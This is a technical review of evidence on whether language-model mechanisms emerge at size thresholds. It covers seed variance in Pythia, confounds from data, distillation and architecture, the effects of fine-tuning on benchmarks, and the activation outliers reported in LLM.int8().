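The main evidence against large variation between seeds comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who compared the ten seeds at each of their five Pythia sizes. They concluded that training is largely stable. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, and larger models did better. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, also gave similar results across seeds. These models were trained from scratch on ordinary text, so they are a more realistic sample than partly reset models or networks trained only to count.

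The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which had spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A developer who trained only one of those two would have seen a drop in performance at the largest size. Statistics of the two runs' parameters began to deviate well before their accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

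Their method for finding outliers is better suited to a single bad run than to a cluster of them. They flagged a run if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. If five of ten runs learn a task and five fail, each run is about one standard deviation from the average, so the rule flags none of them. It would also miss three identical failures among ten, which would be about 1.5 standard deviations away. Their graphs also show the range of the middle half of the runs, which would reveal an even split but could hide two failures out of ten. On four of the eight benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing, so those tasks can't show whether some seeds acquire an ability that others lack.

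The runs also agreed less on individual questions than their similar scores suggest. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onwards, κ was around 0.5. If four options are equally popular, c is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. They can have the same accuracy and still differ on more than a third of the test.

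### Stable averages and unstable skills

The two sets of results are compatible because a benchmark score averages over many skills. For example, a test might draw equally on 100 independent skills, each of which a run has a 50% chance of learning completely and a 50% chance of not learning at all. Each skill would vary as much as possible between runs, but the total score would have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. With 10,000 skills, the standard deviation would be half a percentage point.

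The average loss covers even more skills and varies very little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed in both starting weights and data order. But runs with similar loss can still make quite different predictions, as *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) shows. It compared the next-token probabilities of pairs of runs, using five of the ten seeds at each Pythia size. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' predictions moved sharply apart while each run's loss kept falling. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more similar again, but runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. On rare words, the runs ended up further apart than before training.

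Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between seeds in the same Pythia models when they tested individual skills. Some of the small models never learned to continue a repeated string, and even at around 124 million parameters, most seeds often failed to give the right name when completing a sentence about two people. These differences were too specific to show up in the benchmark averages.

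Each of these tests used a single prompt, which makes both passes and failures less certain. All ten runs with 410 million parameters passed the main repetition prompt, but only seven copied correctly on every prompt in a larger set. When a run learned the task also varied by prompt. A run that fails on one prompt may therefore have a mechanism that works on others.

There is less evidence from larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was fairly stable, as was the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text.

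### The same mechanism in a different place

Some mechanisms form in practically every run. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads formed after roughly 2 billion tokens in every run, slightly earlier and more strongly in the larger models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads also formed at similar times across three seeds, for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. For simple and very useful mechanisms like these, one run per size may be enough to show roughly when they appear in training.

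A mechanism can appear at about the same time in different training runs but in different layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for attention heads that help a model interpret an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to the clarifying word rose at about the same time, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who found such a head in layer 3 of one run and then patched only layer 3 in another could wrongly conclude that the second run lacked it.

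This problem may be worse in deeper models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small transformers 50 times per design, and a 12-layer model five times. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run. In an eight-layer model, average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models diverged more in their middle layers. A form of weight decay made heads considerably more consistent between runs, so even an optimizer setting can affect whether a circuit found in one run has a counterpart in another. Low similarity doesn't prove that a function is missing, since different heads may do the same job.

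### How many runs support a claim of absence

Suppose that a training recipe gives a model of some size a probability q of acquiring a mechanism, and that none of n independent runs has it. The probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without the mechanism | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|
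| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

One run without the mechanism is almost no evidence about other runs of the same size, however many prompts researchers try on it. The bound also holds only if the test would find the mechanism wherever it formed. A single run that has the mechanism is enough to show that a model of that size can acquire it.

Showing that two sizes differ takes fewer runs than showing that models at the smaller size never acquire the mechanism. If four runs at one size all lack the mechanism and four at the next size all have it, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives p = 2/70, or about 3%. With three runs at each size, it gives 10%. Even with four runs, the probability that a run at the smaller size acquires the mechanism could still be as high as 53%, so the result would support the claim that the mechanism becomes more common, but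 not that it was previously impossible.

In the Gemma 3 rhyme experiment, the three smaller models showed almost no effect and the largest showed a strong one. If all four sizes had the same probability q of acquiring the mechanism, this pattern would occur with probability (1 − q)³q, which is at most 10.5%. That is modest evidence against pure chance, and weaker still because a clean threshold at another size would have attracted the same attention. If the probability rose gradually from 20% to 80%, as in the earlier example, the pattern would occur 15% of the time.

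*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reports ten training runs closer to this size, all from scratch with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture and the same data mixture and settings. But van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate checkpoints are not public, so other researchers can't use them to see when a mechanism appeared in each run.

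## Differences in data, training recipe and architecture

Repeating a training run with new seeds measures the effect of chance, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else developers change between models. Suppose a small model trained with recipe A lacks a mechanism, and a large model trained with recipe B has it. The cause could be the size, the recipe or the combination, a problem statisticians call confounding. To find out, someone would have to train the small model with recipe B or the large one with recipe A, because testing the existing models with more prompts or patches can't separate the two effects.

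*Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalyses four published training runs (Pythia-6.9B, Amber-7B, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B) and acknowledges that family, size, data, data order and randomness "vary jointly" among them. With four runs and at least five differences, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of size. Only the two OLMo2 models, which share the same named data mixtures, come close to a comparison of size alone.

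### What changes within one family

Comparing models from a single family removes some of these differences, but developers usually adapt the recipe to the size. They may use distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to match the probabilities a larger one gives to each token. They may also change the attention heads, for example by using grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory (a value is what a head copies from a position).

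The table lists such differences as reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Where a cell has several numbers, they run from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 (dense models) | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 8, 70, 405 |
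| Training tokens (trillions) | 2, 4, 12, 14 | 36 for all | About 15 for all |
| Architecture | Embeddings take up 30%, 17%, 9% and 5% of language parameters; the smallest has no image encoder | 28, 28, 36, 36, 40 and 64 layers; 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 8 query heads per key-value head | 32, 80 and 126 layers; 4, 8 and 16 query heads per key-value head |
| Help from larger models | Distillation during pretraining at every size | Distillation after pretraining for all but the 32-billion-parameter model | The largest model helped to improve the smaller ones after pretraining |

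The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but used about 190 times as much training compute because it was also trained on more text. Training tokens triple between the 4 and 12 billion parameter models, but rise by only a sixth between the 12 and 27 billion parameter models, where the rhyme result changes.

The Qwen3 models are all trained on the same number of tokens, but their depth changes unevenly with size. Only the 32-billion-parameter model has more than 40 layers, so a mechanism that needed 50 layers in sequence would seem to emerge at 32 billion parameters.

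Developers often choose a model's data, training recipe or architecture to suit its size. In the first Gemma family, the 7-billion-parameter model has separate keys and values for each of its 16 heads, while all 8 heads of the 2-billion-parameter model share one set. *Gemma* (2024) explains that sharing had worked well in small models. Averaging over many families doesn't remove such differences, since developers tend to make similar adjustments for size.

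Tokenizers usually differ between model families but not within them. A rhyming word may be one token in Gemma's tokenizer and two in Llama's, which changes what a model has to plan.

The training recipe can matter more than a large difference in size. The Qwen team tested several families' base models (models before post-training) on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Gemma 3 scored 2%, 44%, 78% and 81% from the smallest model to the largest, so the ability seems to appear between 1 and 4 billion parameters. But the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, already scored 60%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 55%, although it has 13 times as many parameters and used more than five times the training compute. One likely reason is that Qwen3's training included a stage of about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text.

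### How a recipe can sharpen, blur or hide a threshold

The effect of changing the token count along with size is easy to calculate. Suppose that the log-odds of finding a mechanism depend on both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

log-odds = k ln N + m ln D + constant

If the number of training tokens D scales in proportion to Nᵍ, the log-odds rise with ln N at a rate of k + mg, and the transition width is 81^(1/(k + mg)). With k = m = 2 and the same number of tokens at every size, the width is 9. Across the full Gemma 3 range, g is about 0.59, which would reduce the width to about 4. If smaller models get more tokens, g is negative and the transition widens. At g = −0.5 the width is 81, and at g = −1 the mechanism is equally common at every size.

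Some developers train their smallest models on more text than their larger ones. The Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion were trained on 7 trillion.

A training recipe can also hide a difference between model sizes by improving small models more than large ones. Meta tried adding GSM8K's training problems at the end of pretraining, while lowering the learning rate. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out problems by 24% but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta left benchmark training sets out of the released models' data, but including them would have made the gap between the two sizes look much smaller.

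Distillation may have a similar effect. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper on predicting manufacturing defects, notes that Llama-3.2-1B learned partly from the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models during pretraining. If Llama-3.2-1B and the 8-billion-parameter model both have a mechanism, it doesn't follow that a model with 1 billion parameters would have learned it from ordinary text.

### A real threshold that moves with the data

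Even in a controlled experiment, a sharp threshold may depend on the data mixture. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. Each model saw 32 billion tokens and was then asked for facts such as a person's birthplace. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then climbed quickly above 60%. The climb began in smaller models when biographies made up a larger share of the training data. Answers were scored by exact match, but similar transitions appeared in the loss.

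Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited storage. In a simplified version of their argument, r is the share of biographies in the data, and each unit of storage spent on them lowers the loss on biographies by g. The loss on web text falls with total storage M as A·M^(−α). Spending the next unit on biographies pays off only if

r·g > (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Below a threshold size, the model does better by ignoring the biographies. Above it, all additional storage goes to biographies until the model has learned them all. The rise is therefore abrupt if the biographies need little storage compared with what the model already uses. A smaller r raises the threshold.

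More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model stayed near zero accuracy even after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues found similar transitions when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line. These results cover only memorised facts and one narrow skill, and the researchers did not look for circuits. But if mechanisms compete for capacity in the same way, a claim that one "appears at 100 million parameters" is incomplete without a description of the data.

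### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the most detailed study of recipe differences in released models. Training on the test task means using knowledge of how people will evaluate a model to choose its training data, for example by adding instructions or multiple-choice questions. It doesn't require training on the test questions themselves, and the researchers don't regard it as cheating.

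They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted

accuracy = chance + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·new + noise

where C is training compute, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

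The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a percentage point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Before fine-tuning, no Pythia model did better than chance on MMLU, but afterwards Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed similar curves.

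Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, older models that were fine-tuned scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning both groups removed the gap. In the second, the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities of the answers' text, but they led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag when they had to choose a lettered option. Much of their advantage therefore came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from knowing more.

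To study emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models and measured c again at several stages of fine-tuning. The table gives the corresponding training compute in operations.

| Task examples seen | Emergence on MMLU | Emergence on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
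| 320,000 | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Fine-tuning lowered the MMLU threshold 23-fold, from roughly the compute used to train Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that used for its 410-million-parameter model, with the scoring rule unchanged. Without fine-tuning, switching to the Brier score did not remove the turn in the curve, so differences in training explain a case that the choice of score does not.

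The fitted equation has a corner whatever the data look like, so a value for c isn't evidence of an abrupt change. A better sign is how well a straight line fits accuracy against log compute. On MMLU, the share of variation this line explained rose from 63% to 95% with fine-tuning, although part of that rise must come from fewer models scoring at chance.

The method also assumes that a model which has already seen plenty of task data gains little from more. Otherwise the newer models would keep their advantage after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left significant gaps on two harder tests, reducing the advantage only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap was no longer significant.

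### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it

If fine-tuning only teaches a model the format of a test, the model already had the ability and the original threshold was misleading. If it teaches the ability itself, the threshold was real for models trained on ordinary text.

For MMLU, the evidence mostly favours the former. The fine-tuning questions came from other tests, so they contained few of the facts that MMLU tests. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, with no fine-tuning, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. GSM8K is less clear, because a model could easily learn some mathematics from 600,000 maths problems with worked solutions.

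In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to avoid this by training models almost without answers. They trained each model first on a single labelled problem, then on the benchmark's questions, rewarding it when its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After the base and fine-tuned models had all been trained this way, the gap almost vanished. The training gave the base model only one correct answer, so most of the ability must already have been latent in it.

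However, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that distillation had added something. Wang and Heckel also warn that majority voting can fail if a model has too little competence to begin with, as is the case for a small model below an apparent threshold. When they used ordinary fine-tuning to train one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source of the examples. A threshold measured after fine-tuning therefore depends on the fine-tuning data.

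The distinction may be partly one of degree. Researchers could measure how many examples models of each size need to reach a fixed accuracy. If that number falls steadily as models grow, there is a usable trend across the small models, even though they all score at chance before seeing the examples.

### Why the same correction fails for a mechanism

If we fine-tuned every Gemma model on rhyming couplets and then repeated the patching experiment, a positive result would show that the fine-tuned model plans its rhymes, but not whether the original model did. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could also change the mechanisms they implement.

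Fine-tuning on the behaviour may not produce the same mechanism in every model. Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested find the rhyme by looking back at the last word of the first line. Training on couplets rewards a correct rhyme however the model finds it, so it could strengthen this mechanism in one model and planning at the line break in another. The models would then reach the same score through increasingly different mechanisms. It is also unclear how to tell whether a mechanism has saturated.

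Changing the prompt is safer than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers can give every model the same few example couplets, try several formats, and see whether a missing mechanism appears. They can still fine-tune in a separate experiment to test whether a small model can acquire the mechanism, if they report results from before and after and include a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text.

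### Attention type and the concentration of circuits

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which six or seven query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of performance on each of three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a repeated sequence and recalling a fact.

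| Model | Right name | Repeated sequence | Fact (same facts for each family) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is large and holds on every task, but it is hard to attribute to attention because there are only two families, each with one type of attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. The prompts for recalling facts also differed, since Pythia completed a sentence while Qwen2.5 answered a question.

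Part of the result may come from how heads are counted. According to Venkatesh, removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. If so, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 removed from Pythia-1.4B on the same task. Counting heads as a share of the total also changes the trend within Pythia. The 135 heads removed from the smallest model are 94% of its heads, while the 93 removed from the largest are 9%. By that measure, Pythia's circuits for recalling facts become much more concentrated as the models get larger.

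The result for repeated sequences in Pythia-160M is also uncertain. Venkatesh finds no working induction circuit in the model, although one head puts 67% of its attention on the correct position. Baherwani and colleagues, however, found that all ten training runs of this size learned to continue a repeated string. The two studies used different prompts, which could explain the disagreement.

Venkatesh also claims a phase transition in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where the most important head for recalling facts moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Three sizes are too few to show how abrupt such a change is. For the smallest model, the table and one passage give the number of heads needed as one, but another passage gives it as eight.

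The study is weak evidence that attention causes concentration, but it is still a good reason not to treat attention as a minor detail when comparing models of different sizes. The number of query heads that share each set of keys and values quadruples from the smallest to the largest model in both Qwen3 and Llama 3, so a difference in circuits within either family could come from attention, size or both.

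### Parameters, compute or loss on the horizontal axis

Plotting a mechanism against compute instead of parameters corrects for some differences in training length. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matches the benchmark scores of Llama 2 with 70 billion, which looks like an anomaly when the models are plotted against parameters. But the smaller model saw over seven times as much text, so training each model took about 7 or 8 × 10²³ operations.

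Plotting results against training compute can hide other differences between models. A shallow model trained for a long time can have the same compute as a deep one trained briefly, which blurs a threshold in depth. The usual formula also leaves out the compute used for a distilled model's teacher, and gives a token of random web text the same weight as a token of carefully chosen maths. For the Gemma rhyme result, changing the axis from parameters to compute makes little difference at the critical step between the two largest models, where compute rises 2.6-fold and parameters rise 2.25-fold.

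Loss accounts for more, because better data, a better optimizer and longer training can all lower it. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about equally on benchmarks at the same loss. That is a strong reason to try loss as the axis, but it works best for models trained with the same recipe. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2's, so models using these two tokenizers that predict text equally well per character would differ by about 24% in loss per token. A distilled model's training loss is not comparable either, because it measures agreement with a teacher model. Researchers can fix both problems by measuring every model's loss per character on the same new text.

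Loss is a result of training, so comparing models at equal loss can remove part of the effect that the comparison is supposed to measure. This happens if greater size produces a mechanism and the mechanism lowers the loss. If models of different sizes show no difference at equal loss, size has no influence on the mechanism beyond its effect on loss. A developer still might not be able to shrink the model and keep the mechanism, because the smaller model might never reach that loss.

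The best approach is to report all three quantities for each model and check whether the threshold falls at a similar value across families for any of them. Agreement on one quantity would be informative, though a few models can easily agree by chance.

### Changing only the size

The cleanest available design uses the same training recipe and data order for every model size. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia this way. They trained every model with a batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, even though that was four to eight times the usual batch size for their smallest models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) slightly overstates the similarity when it describes the Pythia models as "varying only in parameter count".

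The learning rate falls from 0.001 at 70 million parameters to 0.00012 at 12 billion, because large models usually need smaller adjustments to train stably. Using one rate everywhere would suit some sizes better than others and could create a threshold through bad tuning. The best option is to choose in advance a rule for setting the rate and treat that rule as part of the recipe.

When every model trains on the same text, larger models also see fewer tokens per parameter, so separating the effect of size from the effect of this ratio requires training each size on several token counts. The shape of the model can change with size too. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model has 16 attention heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, while its 1-billion-parameter model has 8 with 256 each. If a mechanism appears between those two sizes, researchers should train a few extra models that vary depth,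 width and the number of heads separately.

A clean suite establishes a threshold for only one training recipe, and a different data mixture may move that threshold, as the biography experiments show. Biderman and colleagues trained each of their eight original sizes twice, once on the full dataset and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, so researchers can check whether a mechanism appears at the same size in both. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of duplication, because the smaller dataset has only 207 billion tokens and its models trained on it for about one and a half passes.

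The same approach would take a lot of compute at the size of the Gemma models. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on the 14 trillion tokens that the 27-billion-parameter model received would take about 10²⁴ operations, more than 40 times the compute of the largest Pythia model. Changing only the end of training would take less. Biderman and colleagues did this in a study of gender bias. They retrained models so that most pronouns were feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training, which reduced the measured bias. Doing the same at several sizes with text relevant to a mechanism would test whether late changes in data move the mechanism's threshold, using at most about a fifth of the compute of full runs. This method can't test choices that take effect from the first step, such as depth, attention type or tokenizer.

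## Activation outliers: a claimed threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, made one of the most specific claims of a size threshold inside language models. They found that a few dimensions of a model's activation vectors hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest. As models grow from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, they reported, these outliers suddenly spread to every layer. Later researchers confirmed that the outliers exist but found that they depend heavily on how a model is trained.

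### Why a few large values break 8-bit arithmetic

Language models usually compute with 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces these with shorter ones to save memory, and the simplest 8-bit method converts each value x to a whole number between −127 and 127:

x₈ = round(127 · x / max|x|)

In the models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, ordinary activations lie between about −3.5 and 3.5. If 3.5 is the largest absolute value, 8-bit quantization spreads them over all 255 whole numbers from −127 to 127. But if one dimension holds a value of −58, which was typical of outliers in the 13-billion-parameter model, the ordinary values are rounded to the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8, and those between about −0.23 and 0.23 become zero.

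Using a separate scale for each token doesn't solve this, because the outliers occur in the same dimensions at most positions. LLM.int8() instead multiplies the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16-bit precision and everything else in 8-bit. With this method, the 13-billion-parameter model kept its original perplexity of 12.45. Without treating the outliers separately, its perplexity rose to 16.48. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

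### The reported jump and the removal test

Dettmers and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. They report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rises from 65% to 100% and the share of positions from 35% to 75%.

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1000%, which adds roughly 2 to the loss on each token. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by only 0.1%. This is the right kind of evidence that the outliers play a causal role, but the control is not perfectly matched, because replacing an outlier value of −40 with zero is a much larger change than replacing a value of 2.

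The removal test also shows that outliers matter well below 6.7 billion parameters. Removing the single outlier dimension from the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters, reduced the average attention on the most-attended token from 45% to 19%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the same test reduced it from 35% to 13%.

If the threshold is real, findings from research on small models may not apply to larger ones. The blogger arb8020, in *outlier features*, quotes Dettmers as warning that "one should not try to generalize from <6.7B to beyond". In his blog post *llm int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) called the paper's claims "highly robust" but described the post as more speculative.

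### Where the cut-offs came from

Dettmers and colleagues set the magnitude cut-off at 6 because quantization stopped harming perplexity once they gave special treatment to every dimension with a value of 6 or more. They chose the other two cut-offs so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension. The text gives that model's size as 125 million parameters, but in the appendix Meta's 125-million-parameter model has two outlier dimensions. The model with one is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, whose figures exactly equal both cut-offs.

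Like any cut-offs, these can make a gradual change look sharper, because a dimension that is large in 20% of layers isn't counted. A fixed magnitude cut-off is also easier to pass in a model whose activations are larger overall.

### A step between two developers' models

The sample consists of four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models from Meta, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Dettmers and colleagues mixed developers to make sure that a software bug wasn't producing the outliers. Finding them in all ten models is good evidence that they are real, but mixing developers makes the comparison of sizes less reliable. The table lists the appendix's results from worst to best perplexity.

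| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median outlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Meta | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
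| Meta | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Meta | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is Meta's, so the reported jump compares models from two developers. The developer clearly matters, because the typical outlier in Meta's smallest model is larger than in GPT-J, which has 48 times as many parameters. The table's figures for GPT-J, 62% and 28%, are slightly lower than the 65% and 35% in the paper's text.

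Among Meta's models alone, the share of layers affected goes from 25% to 64%, 52%, 100% and 100%. The rise is still large, but it happens somewhere in the 2.5-fold gap between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. If we fit a logistic curve to the share of positions affected, using GPT-J and Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, the transition width is about 1.3. Replacing GPT-J with Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model raises it to about 4.6, which makes the change look fairly gradual instead of abrupt. Neither estimate is reliable, since each uses two points and assumes that the share would eventually reach 100%. The change within Meta's series could still be abrupt, because nobody tested a size between those two. Each size also has only one training run.

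The damage from quantization doesn't jump at 6.7 billion parameters in these Meta models either. With a separate scale for each token and no special treatment of outliers, 8-bit arithmetic raised perplexity by 40% at 125 million parameters, 6% at 1.3 billion, 4% at 2.7 billion, 6% at 6.7 billion and 32% at 13 billion. Dettmers and colleagues report a sharp loss of accuracy from 6.7 billion parameters onwards, but they measured it in OPT, a different series of Meta models.

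### The smooth curve in the original paper

Dettmers and colleagues, who proposed the threshold, also found evidence against it. When they plotted outliers against perplexity instead of parameters, they saw a smooth exponential trend and concluded that "there is nothing sudden about emergence". They suggested that the shift might be predictable from the trend in smaller models, and that model size is one of several causes, along with the amount and quality of training data.

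The number of outlier dimensions supports this reading. It never falls as perplexity improves, but when plotted against parameters it drops from four in Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model to two in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The share of layers affected is less convincing evidence because it still jumps from 62% to 100% while perplexity improves only from 13.8 to 13.3. Much of the smoothness of a curve through those points therefore comes from the curve-fitting. Plotting against perplexity weakens the case for a threshold in parameters, but ten models from three developers can't show what causes the outliers.

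### Changing the training recipe at a fixed size

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested the cause more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but varied the weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and 16-bit number format. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, and dropout randomly switches off activations during training. The two number formats were fp16 and bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes. The researchers then converted both parameters and activations to 8-bit and measured the average change in score on eight tasks.

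| Training choice | Settings | Change in score after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | −0.09%, −0.26%, −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | On, off | +0.41%, −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.32%, +0.31%, −0.27%, −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.1 | bf16, fp16 | +0.32%, −0.76% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16, fp16 | +0.77%, −1.73% |

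These differences are small. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so the positive numbers suggest noise of at least half a percent. The researchers trained one model per setting and stopped each run after 75,000 steps. The activations give clearer evidence. In one layer, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

Ahmadian and colleagues then used the most favourable settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16) to train four models for longer.

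| Parameters | Average score in 16-bit | Average score in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| 6 billion | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| 13 billion | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| 52 billion | 77.3 | 77.4 |

On three of the tasks, the 52-billion-parameter model lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model. A model can therefore be almost eight times the size of the supposed threshold and still lose almost nothing under simple quantization. Ahmadian and colleagues also compared three ways of encoding token positions and found almost no difference, so the choice of encoding is unlikely to explain the gap between the two models.

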